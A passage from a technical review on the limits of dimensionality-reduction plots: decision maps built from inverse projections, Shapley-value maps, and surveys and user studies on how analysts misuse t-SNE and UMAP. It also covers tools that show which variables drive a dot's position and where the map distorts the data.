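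The most practical reply was that researchers can change a suspected feature and see whether the output changes as expected. The paper accepts that this gives some evidence that a direction matters, but doubts that it can distinguish the feature a model uses from a direction that only resembles it.

Engels and colleagues' results include an example of that difficulty. At layer 8 of Mistral, they moved the day around the circle in two planes, one fitted to the prompts and one taken from the autoencoder's clusters. The old answer's score minus the new answer's fell to −2.58 with the fitted plane and −2.01 with the autoencoder plane, so the fitted plane looks slightly better at that layer alone. When they used the same planes at layer 6, the fitted plane had no effect (0.03), while the autoencoder plane still lowered the difference to −2.32.

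## Maps of a classifier's decisions and attributions

A map of inputs or activations shows a model's output only through the colours of the dots and leaves the space between them blank. A decision map fills in that space by colouring each pixel according to the class that the model gives to a data point reconstructed from the pixel's position.

### Building a decision map

1. Project the data onto the plane with a method such as UMAP or t-SNE. Call this projection $P$.
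2. Train an inverse projection $P^{-1}$, a function that turns a position on the map back into a full data point. Training makes each reconstruction $P^{-1}(P(x))$ as close as possible to the original $x$.
3. Lay a grid of pixels over the map and reconstruct a data point for each pixel.
4. Run the classifier on every reconstructed point and colour the pixel by the resulting class.

A decision zone is an area of one colour, and a decision boundary is the line where two colours meet. For a classifier of handwritten digits, each pixel of the map stands for an artificial image with 784 values.

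An inverse projection returns only one point per position, so it cannot be exact if several data points share a position. Most pixels also have no original data point to compare the reconstruction with. PCA's inverse sets every component outside the plotted plane to its average. In the earlier example of a product of two hidden variables, the output would therefore be 0 at every pixel and no boundary would appear.

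Three programs for mapping a classifier's decisions are well established. DBM usually combines UMAP with a neural network trained to invert it. SDBM trains one network both to project the data and to reconstruct them, using class labels as an additional guide. DeepView uses a version of UMAP in which distances also depend on the classifier's output, so its layout changes with the classifier.

### A surface in the data space

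Wang and Telea (2024) examined which part of the data space decision maps show in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. They trained six types of classifier on three measurements from each of 100 iris flowers of two species. With only three variables, they could run each classifier on a fine grid throughout the space and draw its true decision zones. The points reconstructed from the map's pixels formed a thin surface passing through or near the flowers' data points. A boundary on the map is the curve where this surface cuts the true boundary, and the map doesn't show how the classifier behaves away from the surface.

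The surface cannot be drawn with more variables, so they estimated its dimension. For each point, they applied PCA to its 120 nearest neighbours and counted the components needed to explain more than 95% of the variance. The table gives the average counts for the original data and the same data after projection and reconstruction.

| Data (number of variables) | Original | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
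|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters (10) | 9.67 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| Gaussian clusters (30) | 26.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| Gaussian clusters (100) | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Smartphone motion data (561) | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| Handwritten digits (784) | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

The estimate was exactly 2 almost everywhere with DBM and SDBM for points reconstructed from a grid of 500 × 500 pixels. With DeepView it averaged 2.20 and reached 9 near some data points, but it fell to almost 2 when Wang and Telea enlarged such areas with a finer grid. DeepView therefore also produces a two-dimensional surface, but a more sharply folded one.

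Calculus suggests the same result. Close to a pixel $p$, a differentiable inverse projection is approximately linear,

$$P^{-1}(p+\varepsilon)\approx P^{-1}(p)+J\varepsilon,$$

and the matrix $J$ has only two columns, one for each map coordinate. Neighbouring pixels can therefore spread out in at most two directions. Wang and Telea point out that a continuous function of two coordinates could in principle fill a space of higher dimension, as space-filling curves do. Their measurements show that existing programs come nowhere near this.

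A 2025 extension, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, added the inverse projections iLAMP, RBF and iMDS. It also changed the estimate of dimension to the number of components that each hold at least 1% of the variance. By this count, the digits have about 20 dimensions instead of 53, so the figures for the original data are rough. The new count is especially unsuitable for the clusters with 100 variables, which it estimated at 39.63 dimensions, because the average component there holds exactly 1% of the variance and many fall just below that. These problems hardly affect the finding about surfaces, because two components held nearly all the variance in most areas of the maps.

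iLAMP and RBF reproduce the original data points exactly, but between those points they also produce surfaces. iMDS seemed to be an exception, with a high dimension across the whole map. It locates each reconstructed point by its distances to randomly chosen data points, much as satellite navigation finds a position. Blumberg, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MultiInv*, who developed the method further, state its key assumption, which is that distances on the map match those in the data. On the handwritten digits, the mean squared error of iMDS was about 619,000, compared with less than 0.06 for DBM, SDBM and DeepView, and its reconstructed images looked like noise. Wang and Telea conclude that iMDS produces a plane with a large amount of random noise added.

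Both studies used only two real data sets, but the argument from calculus makes a different result on other data sets unlikely for programs of this kind.

### Boundaries and islands

The shape of the surface affects how complicated a classifier looks. Logistic regression separates two classes with a flat boundary, but a crumpled surface can cross that boundary many times. In the iris experiment, DeepView and iLAMP produced complex boundaries for logistic regression and other classifiers whose true boundaries were smooth. Wang and Telea therefore prefer smoother surfaces, such as those of DBM, SDBM and RBF, even though the DBM and SDBM surfaces do not pass exactly through the data.

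Small zones surrounded by another class, called islands, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, list three explanations. The projection may have put dissimilar points together, the data may contain a real pocket of another class, or the classifier may have mislabelled points that resemble their neighbours. A fold in the surface can also create islands by cutting one connected zone into several pieces.

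A decision map can also omit a zone. The decision tree in the iris experiment assigned one species to two separate regions of the data space. In the 2024 study, only DBM's map showed both. In the 2025 study, DBM projected the data with multidimensional scaling instead of UMAP, and none of the six methods showed two separate zones. A continuous inverse projection turns a connected zone on the map into a connected set of data points, so it cannot merge two regions that are separate in the data. If such a map shows a single zone for that species, its surface must have missed one of the two regions completely.

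### Distances to the boundary

People often treat a dot's distance from a boundary as a measure of how certain its classification is. Wang (2025), in *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*, did this with samples of pyrite, a mineral whose trace elements give clues to where it formed. The classifier labelled 91% of the test samples correctly, and 88% lay in the correct zone of an SDBM map. Some samples from the Zaozigou gold deposit lay near the zones of two other types of pyrite, which Wang interpreted as a sign of similarity to those types. Independent dating of the deposit supported the geological conclusion, but distance on the map alone would have been weak evidence.

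A point can be closer to the true boundary than it looks on the map, because the nearest part of the boundary may not lie on the surface that the map shows. If a flat surface meets a flat boundary at an angle $\theta$, a point on the surface at distance $s$ from the visible line is only $s\sin\theta$ from the boundary. In the iris experiment, the two met at roughly right angles, so the distances would agree. But for a randomly oriented plane in a space with 784 variables, $\sin\theta$ is typically about $\sqrt{2/784}$, or 0.05, and the boundary would be 20 times closer than it looks. The surfaces in decision maps follow the data and are not random, so this figure only illustrates how large the error could be.

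Wang estimated each pixel's true distance to the decision boundary by searching for the smallest change to its reconstructed point that would alter the predicted class. Pixels near a visible boundary were usually near a true one too. But some DBM maps had zones without data in which even the central pixels were close to a true boundary. On the smartphone data, one such zone was also very far from any training point. Wang suggests that the map's square shape may be the cause, because the data are unlikely to fill a square evenly and the inverse projection then has to extrapolate far beyond them.

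Another test reconstructed a data point from a pixel, projected it back onto the map, and repeated this up to ten times to see whether its class changed. Many pixels in DBM's empty zones changed class after the first round, so an island in such a zone is poor evidence about the classifier.

### Different maps of the same model

The same classifier can look quite different on different maps because each method constructs its own surface. In a comparison first published in 2023, Wang, Machado and Telea applied DBM, SDBM and DeepView to four types of classifier and four real data sets. SDBM produced long zones radiating from a centre, DeepView produced compact blobs, and DBM produced more irregular shapes. These patterns recurred across data sets, so they reflect the mapping method at least as much as the classifier.

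No method was best on every dataset. DBM scored best on handwritten digits, SDBM on images of clothing, and DeepView on news articles, where DBM failed. On the smartphone data, SDBM and DeepView scored about equally well. Maps that look alike can differ in reliability. On simple synthetic clusters, all three methods placed every test point in the correct zone, but pixels' classes were less stable under repeated projection and reconstruction with SDBM (average stability 0.80) than with DBM or DeepView (both 0.99).

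Blumberg and colleagues note that users need ways to tell whether an artefact comes from the inverse projection or the model. Comparing several maps can show that a feature depends on the method, but agreement between them is weaker evidence because they could all miss the same region.

### Moving the surface

*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface. It trains one network to summarise in 16 numbers what the projection has lost about each data point. A second network is trained to predict the point's map position from this summary, and the first network is penalised whenever the prediction succeeds, so the summary holds mostly information that the map position does not. A third network reconstructs the data point from the position and the summary.

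For a pixel without a data point, the program interpolates the summaries of the surrounding data. The user can then choose a position $p_s$ on the map and a target data point, and use a slider $\alpha$ to move the summary $z$ towards the target's summary $z_t$:

$$z_{\text{new}}(p)=z(p)+\alpha\,e^{-\lVert p-p_s\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,\big(z_t-z(p_s)\big).$$

The exponential factor makes the change strongest at the chosen position and weaker farther away, so the surface bulges towards the target (or away from it if $\alpha$ is negative).

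Without user control, the reconstructed points again had a dimension of about 2. Combining the surfaces from 50 slider settings raised it to about 3, as one would expect from adding a third adjustable number. This is still far below the dimension of most image data. Each picture shows a single surface, so the user has to explore many pictures.

Without user control, reconstruction errors were similar to those of three older methods. When Wang and colleagues supplied the exact summary of each test image instead of an interpolated one, the errors fell for images of handwritten digits and clothing. This shows that the summary contains useful information, but exact summaries are available only for real data points.

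The only evidence for decision maps is one demonstration with six synthetic classes and three variables, in which moving the surface revealed other parts of the classifier's zones. A study with 15 participants tested image editing instead. All 15 transferred a facial expression from one dog to another, but they generally failed to transfer it to a cat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot easily predict what the slider will change, because this depends on what the projection lost.

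### Plots of attribution scores

An analyst can also project attribution scores instead of the inputs. These scores estimate each variable's contribution. Shapley values, a common choice, come from game theory. They average the effect of adding a variable over all the orders in which the variables could be added.

For two variables, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the variables in $S$ keep their actual values and the others vary over a background data set. The Shapley value of the first variable is

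$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big].$$

Suppose the model multiplies two variables that are each −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common in the background data. The average output is 0 when neither variable or only one is known, so $v(\varnothing)=v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=x_1x_2$. Each variable's Shapley value is therefore $x_1x_2/2$.

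| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Output | Shapley values $(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (½, ½) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (½, ½) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−½, −½) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (−½, −½) |

The two classes now separate perfectly, and variables that the model ignores no longer affect the map because their Shapley values are 0. But (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are opposites in the data, now share a point, and the plot no longer distinguishes the two ways of reaching each class. This information is lost before any dimensionality reduction, so a better projection cannot recover it.

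The point (½, ½) also does not show that the variables interact. A model that outputs $(x_1+x_2)/2$ has no interaction, yet with the same background its Shapley values for (1, 1) are also ½ and ½. A reader needs the original values to tell the models apart, because in the product model $\phi_1$ can change sign while $x_1$ stays the same.

The plot also depends on the background data. If each variable is independently 1 in 75% of the background data, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) still coincide, now at (0.375, 0.375), but the other two inputs separate, to (−0.125, −1.125) and (−1.125, −0.125). The plot then has three groups instead of two, although the model is the same.

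### Decision maps in Shapley space

In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) use Shapley values to arrange decision maps. They calculate the values for each data point and project them with t-SNE. They then train the inverse projection to return the original data point instead of its Shapley values, so the classifier can process the reconstructed points as usual.

The method was tested on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and four classes of small photographs (CIFAR-4). Map accuracy is the share of data points whose zone on the map matches the class the model predicts for them.

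| Data | Model accuracy | Map accuracy from inputs | Map accuracy from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The improvement is large on SVHN, where the ordinary map was broken into many small zones that wrongly made the classifier look poor. On the other two data sets, map accuracy fell by five percentage points, although Watkin and colleagues consider the zones on the CIFAR-4 map clearer.

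Groups look clearer on a map of Shapley values partly because of how the values are defined. For each output, a point's Shapley values add up to the model's output for that point minus its average output, so points with different predictions must have different Shapley values. Separation on such a map is therefore not evidence that the classes are separate in the data.

The product example also shows how the inverse projection can fail. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same position, and the reconstruction with the smallest average squared error is their midpoint, (0, 0), where the model's output is 0 and belongs to neither class. Something similar may have happened with the images. Watkin and colleagues found that house numbers reconstructed from Shapley space had muted colours, as averages of differently coloured images would, while CIFAR-4 reconstructions did not resemble the originals.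 On the CIFAR-4 map, a large cluster of aeroplanes had no aeroplane zone beneath it. Watkin and colleagues accept poor reconstructions because the map is meant to show the model's behaviour. However, the colours show its behaviour on the reconstructed points, which still form a fixed surface, so poor reconstructions make the map less informative about real images.

Shapley values sometimes keep different ways of reaching a class separate. On the SVHN map, the digits 3 and 7 each had several zones, which differed in whether the digit was lighter or darker than its background. Based on this observation, Watkin and colleagues retrained the classifier, filtering images of those two digits to keep only the edges. They report an accuracy gain of 1.3%, twice the gain from an earlier study that filtered all the digits. The comparison is fair only if they did not use the true class to choose which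 test images to filter, since filtering would otherwise reveal that a digit was a 3 or a 7.

The calculation took about 21 hours for the full SVHN data. A sample of 10,000 images took about three hours and gave a similar map accuracy of 86.2%.

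## Surveys, interviews and experiments with readers

A distortion matters only if someone relies on the part of the map it affects. Researchers have studied how people use these maps by reviewing published papers, interviewing analysts and giving readers tasks with known answers.

### Which methods people use

The choice of method depends on the field. Cashman and colleagues read 71 papers closely and analysed a further set of 21,249 publications from 2013 to 2023, all outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. Each publication in this larger set cites at least one of 78 papers that introduced a reduction method. t-SNE was among the three most cited methods in 18 of 20 subject areas and PCA in 16, but UMAP was among them only in biology and medicine.

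In the 71 papers, however, PCA was by far the most common method. Citation counts probably understate its use, because many researchers use such an old method without citing a source. PCA also suits small tables, and many of the tables were small. Among papers that reported the number of variables, the average was 2,186 in biology and 751 in chemistry, but only 19 in business and 12 in physics.

The closest equivalent for machine learning is *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023), a review of 52 papers that present interactive visual tools for understanding or improving models. Sixteen of the papers (30.8%) used t-SNE or a similar projection, and 12 used methods such as PCA, UMAP or multidimensional scaling. Two deliberately avoided projections like t-SNE. One of these explained that users found results harder to interpret when the tool lost its connection to the data.

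### Counting misuse

The largest review of how well reduction methods match their purposes is *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026). Visual analytics combines computation with interactive plots so that people can explore data. The researchers found 312 papers published since 2008 and kept the 136 that apply existing reduction methods. t-SNE appears in 75 of these and UMAP in 31.

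The review distinguishes seven tasks and judges which of the four most common methods suit each one.

| Task | Methods judged suitable |
|---|---|
| Finding a point's neighbours | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Judging distances between points | PCA, MDS |
| Judging how separate classes are | PCA, MDS |
| Judging distances between clusters | PCA, MDS |
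| Comparing the density of clusters | PCA, MDS |

Two people independently classified each paper's methods, tasks and reasons. If a paper did not state its task, they inferred it from the examples. Their initial agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences in three rounds of discussion.

Most papers used a suitable method for the first three tasks, but far fewer did for the other four. t-SNE had the most cases of misuse, while UMAP had the highest rate. The pattern was similar in papers published after the Distill guide to t-SNE (2016) and after Coenen and Pearce's guide to UMAP (2019), so the guides do not seem to have solved the problem.

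Of the papers, 44% give no reason for their choice of method, and some of the others give poor reasons. Several cite the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves global structure. One argues that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity is why its maps can differ from run to run.

### Problems with the coding rule

In their review, Jeon and colleagues judge suitability almost entirely by which method a paper used. They acknowledge that settings such as perplexity also matter, but hardly any of the papers reported them.

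Under the rule, using a single map both to find clusters and to judge the distances between them counts as at least partial misuse, because none of the four methods in the table suits both tasks. This may partly explain why about half of the uses of PCA and MDS also counted as misuse.

The rule also assumes that PCA shows distances better than t-SNE and UMAP do. Han's audit, described earlier, found exceptions, and PCA's advantage was often small. Some uses of PCA that the review counts as correct may therefore be unreliable too. Reading distances off t-SNE maps is still a mistake, because those distances can be badly wrong even where PCA does no better.

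The assumption about outliers is weaker still. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE limits how far an outlier can stand apart, and in their experiments PCA showed outliers better. If the rule is wrong here, it counts some misuses of t-SNE as correct and some reasonable uses of PCA as misuse.

Using PCA to find clusters counts as misuse in this review, and Cashman and colleagues also criticise it. The main risk is missing clusters, because PCA never lengthens a distance and so can hide a gap between clusters but not create one. Two separate groups on a PCA map are therefore better evidence that the data contains two clusters than a single group is that it contains only one.

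The rule has better support on class separation and density, which t-SNE and UMAP do distort.

### What readers get right

Jeon and colleagues support their rule partly with a controlled experiment, *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*. Its 60 participants, nearly all graduate students, looked at maps of eight data sets made with 12 methods. The dots were grey, except for a point or cluster highlighted in red for some tasks. Participants answered by circling a group of dots.

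The researchers used the data sets' class labels as the true clusters. They measured precision, the share of the selected points that belonged to the right cluster, and recall, the share of the right cluster that the participant selected. The last column of the table gives the expected precision of selecting one complete cluster at random, calculated from the number of clusters in each data set.

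| Task | Most precise method | Average of 12 methods | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find all the clusters | UMAP, 89% | 69% | – |
| Find the cluster a point belongs to | UMAP, 86% | 67% | 21% |
| Find the cluster nearest to a given one | UMAP, 44% | 32% | 28% |
| Find the densest cluster | t-SNLE (a linear version of t-SNE), 41% | 29% | 21% |

People were good at finding clusters, but on average they were little better than chance at identifying the nearest one. The comparison is rough because, on a map that mixes clusters together, even a sensible selection includes the wrong points. Comparing clusters was also the most common task in the papers Cashman and colleagues sampled, though the comparison was not always by distance.

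The results for distance do not clearly favour PCA. Its precision was 39%, significantly below UMAP's 44%, while its recall was 74% against UMAP's 54%. When a map merges several clusters, readers select the whole mass, which produces high recall with low precision, so PCA's recall is not clear evidence that it showed distances better. The researchers had predicted that PCA would do best on this task and that global methods would beat local ones, and they rejected both hypotheses. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that global methods such as PCA let people compare these distances more accurately. Their citation is fairer for density, where MDS did significantly better than both t-SNE and UMAP.

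They also cite the experiment as evidence that t-SNE and UMAP are best for finding outliers, but it had no outlier-finding task. The closest task was to name the cluster of a highlighted point near that cluster's edge. A map helps with this by keeping the point close to its cluster, whereas it should keep an outlier away from every cluster.

Two features of the design favoured t-SNE and UMAP. Before the main experiment, 20 other students, who knew the number and size of the true classes, chose the best of five settings for each adjustable method and data set. This tuning could not help PCA, which had no setting to adjust, and an analyst with new data would not know the classes. The researchers also chose data sets whose classes were visibly separate on a map from at least one method. Because every data set had clusters, the experiment could not measure how often people see clusters in data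 that have none.

### Tuning a map until it looks right

Analysts usually choose the settings for dimensionality reduction themselves. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly use these methods, six in visual analytics and six in other fields, including chemistry, bioinformatics and computer vision. Eight had tuned t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four of the eight had done so without understanding what the settings did.

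This kind of tuning weakens the evidence that a map provides. Since t-SNE can show clumps in pure noise, someone who tries many settings and keeps the map with the clearest clusters may be choosing clusters that do not exist in the data. A reader who sees only the final map cannot tell how many others the analyst rejected.

Most of the papers that Cashman and colleagues read name the software but not optional settings such as perplexity. Cashman and colleagues think most of these researchers used the defaults. If so, the researchers did not tune the plots for appearance, but the defaults might suit the data badly. For the machine-learning tools, some papers gave only the values of the settings, while others explained how they had chosen them.

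The interviews suggest several other reasons for choosing t-SNE or UMAP. Five people had followed a colleague's recommendation, and two had asked a language model, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of them could hardly tell the three apart. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these reasons are.

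*Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study in which participants choosing a map to analyse were also swayed by how striking it looked, not only by how faithfully it showed the data. The researchers call this bias "visual interestingness". It was stronger when colours marked the class labels and when participants had less time to look. Both conditions are common, since papers often colour maps by class and many readers only glance at a figure.

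Participants in the experiment with 12 methods also ranked the maps, giving 12 points to the best and 1 to the worst. UMAP averaged 9.26 points, t-SNE 8.60 and PCA 5.86. NMF, a linear method, came last with 4.53, although it had the highest recall of all methods for finding the nearest cluster (75%) and almost the same precision as UMAP. The instructions were to rank maps by how well they separated clusters, so the result does not show that people would choose UMAP for comparing distances. But someone who picks the map with the clearest clusters and then uses it for every task would make the mistake of comparing distances with UMAP.

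A preference for clear clusters is not always a bias. The methods' ranking by preference correlated at 0.73 with their ranking by precision in finding clusters. But the clusters in those data were real, and the preference becomes harmful when a method or setting exaggerates the separation between clusters.

Replacing the analyst's visual judgement with a quality score may not help. In his dissertation, *Dimensionality Reduction Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, Jeon (2025) argues that scores based on class labels amplify the same bias.

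Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight researchers who specialise in dimensionality reduction. Five blamed its misuse on the convenient, well-maintained software for t-SNE and UMAP, and two suggested that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters. All eight agreed that misuse persists, but this is weak evidence of how common it is, because the interviewers recruited researchers whose papers address the misuse, showed them the findings, and then asked why it continues. Jeon and colleagues recommend automating part of the choice of method and settings while leaving the final decision to the analyst.

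Hyeon Jeon co-wrote the 136-paper review, the study of four scientific fields and the experiment on appearance, so the agreement among these three studies is less independent than it may seem.

### Whether a wrong reading changed a conclusion

Jeon and colleagues did not reanalyse the data behind the 136 papers, so their review can show that a method was a poor match for a task, but not that the resulting claim was false. An analyst might misjudge the distance between two clusters but never rely on that distance, or might confirm the finding by other means.

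The consequences of a misleading map depend on its role in the research. Cashman and colleagues describe a chemistry study in which researchers used PCA to identify molecules in fly brains that might respond to a drug. They then measured each candidate and tested the differences statistically. A misleading map could have wasted their time or made them miss a molecule of interest, but a false lead would probably have failed the later test.

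More often, the papers in the sample used the map itself as the test. One study measured honey with an electronic sensor and took the separation of honeys from different flowers on a PCA map as evidence that the sensor could identify the flower. In a study of turmeric plants, PCA did not clearly separate three species, but a method that uses the species labels did. If the researchers had relied on PCA alone, they might have concluded that their measurements could not distinguish the species. The separation found using the labels still needs to be checked on new samples, because such a method can separate groups by chance when there are many variables. Cashman and colleagues suggest that training a classifier on all the variables may be a better test than looking at a map.

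Some researchers also calculate with the map's coordinates. One team used a neural network to reduce images of mouse brain activity to two dimensions, measured how widely the points for each task spread around their centre, and drew conclusions from the differences. The network can stretch some regions more than others, so these differences may be distortions. Cashman and colleagues pointed out this risk but did not repeat the calculation on the original images, so it is unknown whether the conclusions were wrong.

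The evidence on machine-learning tools has a similar gap. Subramonyam and Hullman found that only 19 of the 52 papers described or measured how acting on an insight from the tool affected the model. Every paper included a case study, but these often relied on a few experts, some of whom had helped design the tool. The count includes tools that did not use projections, so it does not show how often projections mislead people about a model.

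To show that a map caused a false conclusion, researchers must repeat the analysis without the map. Chari and Pachter did this for the two data-merging programs described earlier, and the apparent difference between the programs largely disappeared. Experiments could measure how often such errors occur by asking people realistic questions about data whose structure is known. De Bodt and colleagues write that studies of how people use these maps are still relatively rare, and that the field needs larger ones in which participants explore data with a specific goal.

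## Safeguards that show the variables and the errors on the map

Readers might avoid some of these mistakes if maps also showed which variables influence a dot's position and where the map misrepresents the data. Researchers have developed tools for each.

### Axis lines for nonlinear maps

On a PCA map, the loadings show which way a dot would move if one of its variables increased. *DimReader* (Faust, Glickenstein and Scheidegger, 2017) extends this idea to methods whose axes have no meaning, including t-SNE, by drawing curved grid lines for one variable at a time.

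1. Choose a variable, such as petal length in a set of iris flowers.
2. Calculate how each dot would move if that variable were slightly larger for that flower alone. This is the derivative $\partial y_i/\partial x_{ij}$ of dot $i$'s map position with respect to variable $j$. To get it, the program runs the projection method on pairs $(a,b)$, where $a$ is a value and $b$ its derivative. Every arithmetic step updates both, for example $(a,b)\times(c,d)=(ac,\;ad+bc)$.
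3. Fit a surface $f$ over the map whose slope at each dot matches the movement, so that $\nabla f(y_i)\approx\partial y_i/\partial x_{ij}$.
4. Draw the contour lines of $f$. Each dot would move roughly at right angles to the nearest line.

Increasing the variable for all flowers at once would not work, because it would leave every distance, and therefore the t-SNE map, unchanged.

On a PCA map, the lines are straight, parallel and evenly spaced. On other maps they may curve, which means the same change moves dots in different directions in different places. The lines are closest together where dots would move farthest, which is easy to misread because stretching an axis on an ordinary plot moves its grid lines apart.

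The lines can expose an artefact. On a map of the irises made with locally linear embedding, no change to the variables would have moved one cluster's dots along the cluster's length. Faust and colleagues took this as a sign that the cluster's shape came from the method.

For t-SNE, the program runs only one more optimisation step from the finished map. This step gives the direction in which a dot first moves, which may differ from the direction of its final position.

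### Scores for each variable

Other tools give each variable a score. Several adapt LIME, a technique that explains a model's output for one input by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for similar inputs. To explain one point, LXDR projects new points close to it and fits a separate linear model for each map axis. Each variable therefore gets two scores, which depend on how the map happens to be rotated. A variable that moves a dot one unit to the right scores 1 and 0, but if the map is rotated 45 degrees, it scores 0.71 and 0.71. LXDR also works only with methods that can place new points on an existing map, which ordinary t-SNE cannot do.

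ClusterShapley, which Marcílio-Jr and Eler introduced in 2021, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each variable contributes to a point's membership in a cluster. The user has to define the clusters first.

Rainer and colleagues, whose calculation found the variable Y8 that colouring had missed, fit a PCA model to the original data. They take the difference between two clusters along each retained component, divide it by that component's spread, and convert the results back into contributions from the variables. They also show how far each point lies from the PCA model, because the explanation is unreliable for points that the model fits badly. They use the UMAP map only to select the clusters, so the contributions describe how the clusters differ in the data and do not explain why a gap appears between them on the map.

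Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, look for the smallest change to a data point that would move it to another position on the map. In one test, they simulated a faulty pressure sensor in a water network with 29 sensors, which made some measurements appear as outliers. The changes needed to move these outliers back among the normal points correctly identified the sensor. But many different data points share a map position, so there are usually many such changes. Artelt and colleagues therefore calculate several that alter different variables.

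### How FADEx scores variables

Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, calculate both variable scores and a measure of distortion from the data and the finished map. For each point $x$ with map position $y$, FADEx takes the nearest neighbours $x_\ell$ in the data and finds the matrix $J$ that best predicts their positions on the map:

$$y_\ell-y\approx J\,(x_\ell-x).$$

Closer neighbours count more, and a penalty keeps the entries of $J$ moderate. For data with more than 50 variables, FADEx first applies PCA to the neighbourhood. It then decomposes $J$ into two directions in the data, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with stretch factors $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2$. According to this local approximation, a step of length 1 along $v_1$ moves a dot by $\lambda_1$ on the map. The score of variable $j$ is

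$$\phi_j=|x_j|\left(|v_{1j}|+\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}|v_{2j}|\right).$$

Rotating the map does not change these scores, which is an advantage over LXDR. But the factor $|x_j|$ is a weakness because it makes the score depend on where the variable's scale starts. Recording temperatures in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius changes no distances and so leaves the map the same, but it multiplies the score of a point at 20 °C (293 K) by nearly 15. Rescaling every variable to run from 0 to 1 removes this discrepancy, but a point with the lowest value of a variable then always scores 0 for it.

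The same factor complicates the tests. Meneses and colleagues built three clusters by shifting a different set of four variables in each, and FADEx gave the correct four the highest scores. But the shift also made those variables' values about three to five times as large as the others, so the formula would favour them even if all variables affected position equally.

In another test, they removed the 15 of 64 pixels that FADEx scored highest from images of the digit 0, then mapped the digits again. The cluster of zeros broke up or mixed with other digits more than when they removed the pixels LXDR chose. Because $|x_j|$ gives bright pixels higher scores, FADEx may have done well partly because removing its top pixels erased much of the digit.

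### Which tools can show an interaction

None of the scores above can identify an interaction between two variables. DimReader, LXDR and FADEx approximate the map locally with a linear function, in which the effect of changing two variables together is the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one map coordinate equals $x_1x_2$ and another equals $x_1+x_2$. At the point (1, 1), both have a slope of 1 in each variable, so a linear approximation cannot distinguish them. The contribution scores from Rainer and colleagues also add up the effects of single variables. Shapley values include the effect of an interaction but divide it between the variables.

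DimVis, which trains a model to tell a selected UMAP cluster from the other points, can show interactions between pairs. The model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up a curve for each variable and a surface for each of a number of pairs:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k).$$

The tool ranks the curves and surfaces by their average contribution. A user can then view a surface $f_{jk}$ as a heat map, which revealed the XOR pattern in the breast tumour samples. In a related approach, *DimBridge* (2024) explains a selected shape with logical conditions on the variables.

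Readers can misinterpret even a correct ranking of variables. Salmanian and colleagues describe an imaginary physician who uses DimVis on the records of 768 Pima women tested for diabetes. She selects one half of a split cluster, and the model distinguishes it from the other records with perfect precision and recall. She concludes that the whole cluster has low insulin and that its halves differ in skin thickness, with most values in one half between 0 and 8.25. But zeros in the insulin and skin thickness columns stand for missing measurements, so the map may have grouped the women by which tests they had.

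### Colouring the errors

The simplest way to show errors is to colour each dot by how well the map preserves its neighbourhood. Each dot has as many false neighbours as missing ones, so showing the two separately requires measuring how serious the errors are rather than counting them, for example by calculating trustworthiness and continuity for each point.

CheckViz, which Lespinats and Aupetit introduced in 2011, shows both types of error at once with a two-dimensional colour scale. Each dot's colour fills the area that is closer to it than to any other dot. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* notes that isolated dots get large areas and so attract too much attention, and that readers may think the colour describes the empty space when it describes only the dot.

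The paper's own Gap Index does describe the empty space. It divides the map into triangles with dots at their corners and finds the triangles that the same points form in the data. If a triangle takes up a share $a$ of the total area on the map and a share $A$ in the data, its distortion is

$$\frac{a-A}{\max(a,A)}.$$

A triangle that covers 4% of the area on the map but 1% in the data has a distortion of 0.75. The display colours such stretched triangles red and compressed ones blue. In one test with 2,000 random points on a flat sheet, t-SNE's map showed patterns that weren't in the data, yet its stress and trustworthiness scores were almost the same as those of PCA's perfect map.

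FADEx uses the larger stretch factor, $\lambda_1$, as its distortion score. To test it, Meneses and colleagues compared it with the distance ratio, which is the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbours on the map divided by the average distance in the data. They used up to 500 points from each of seven data sets.

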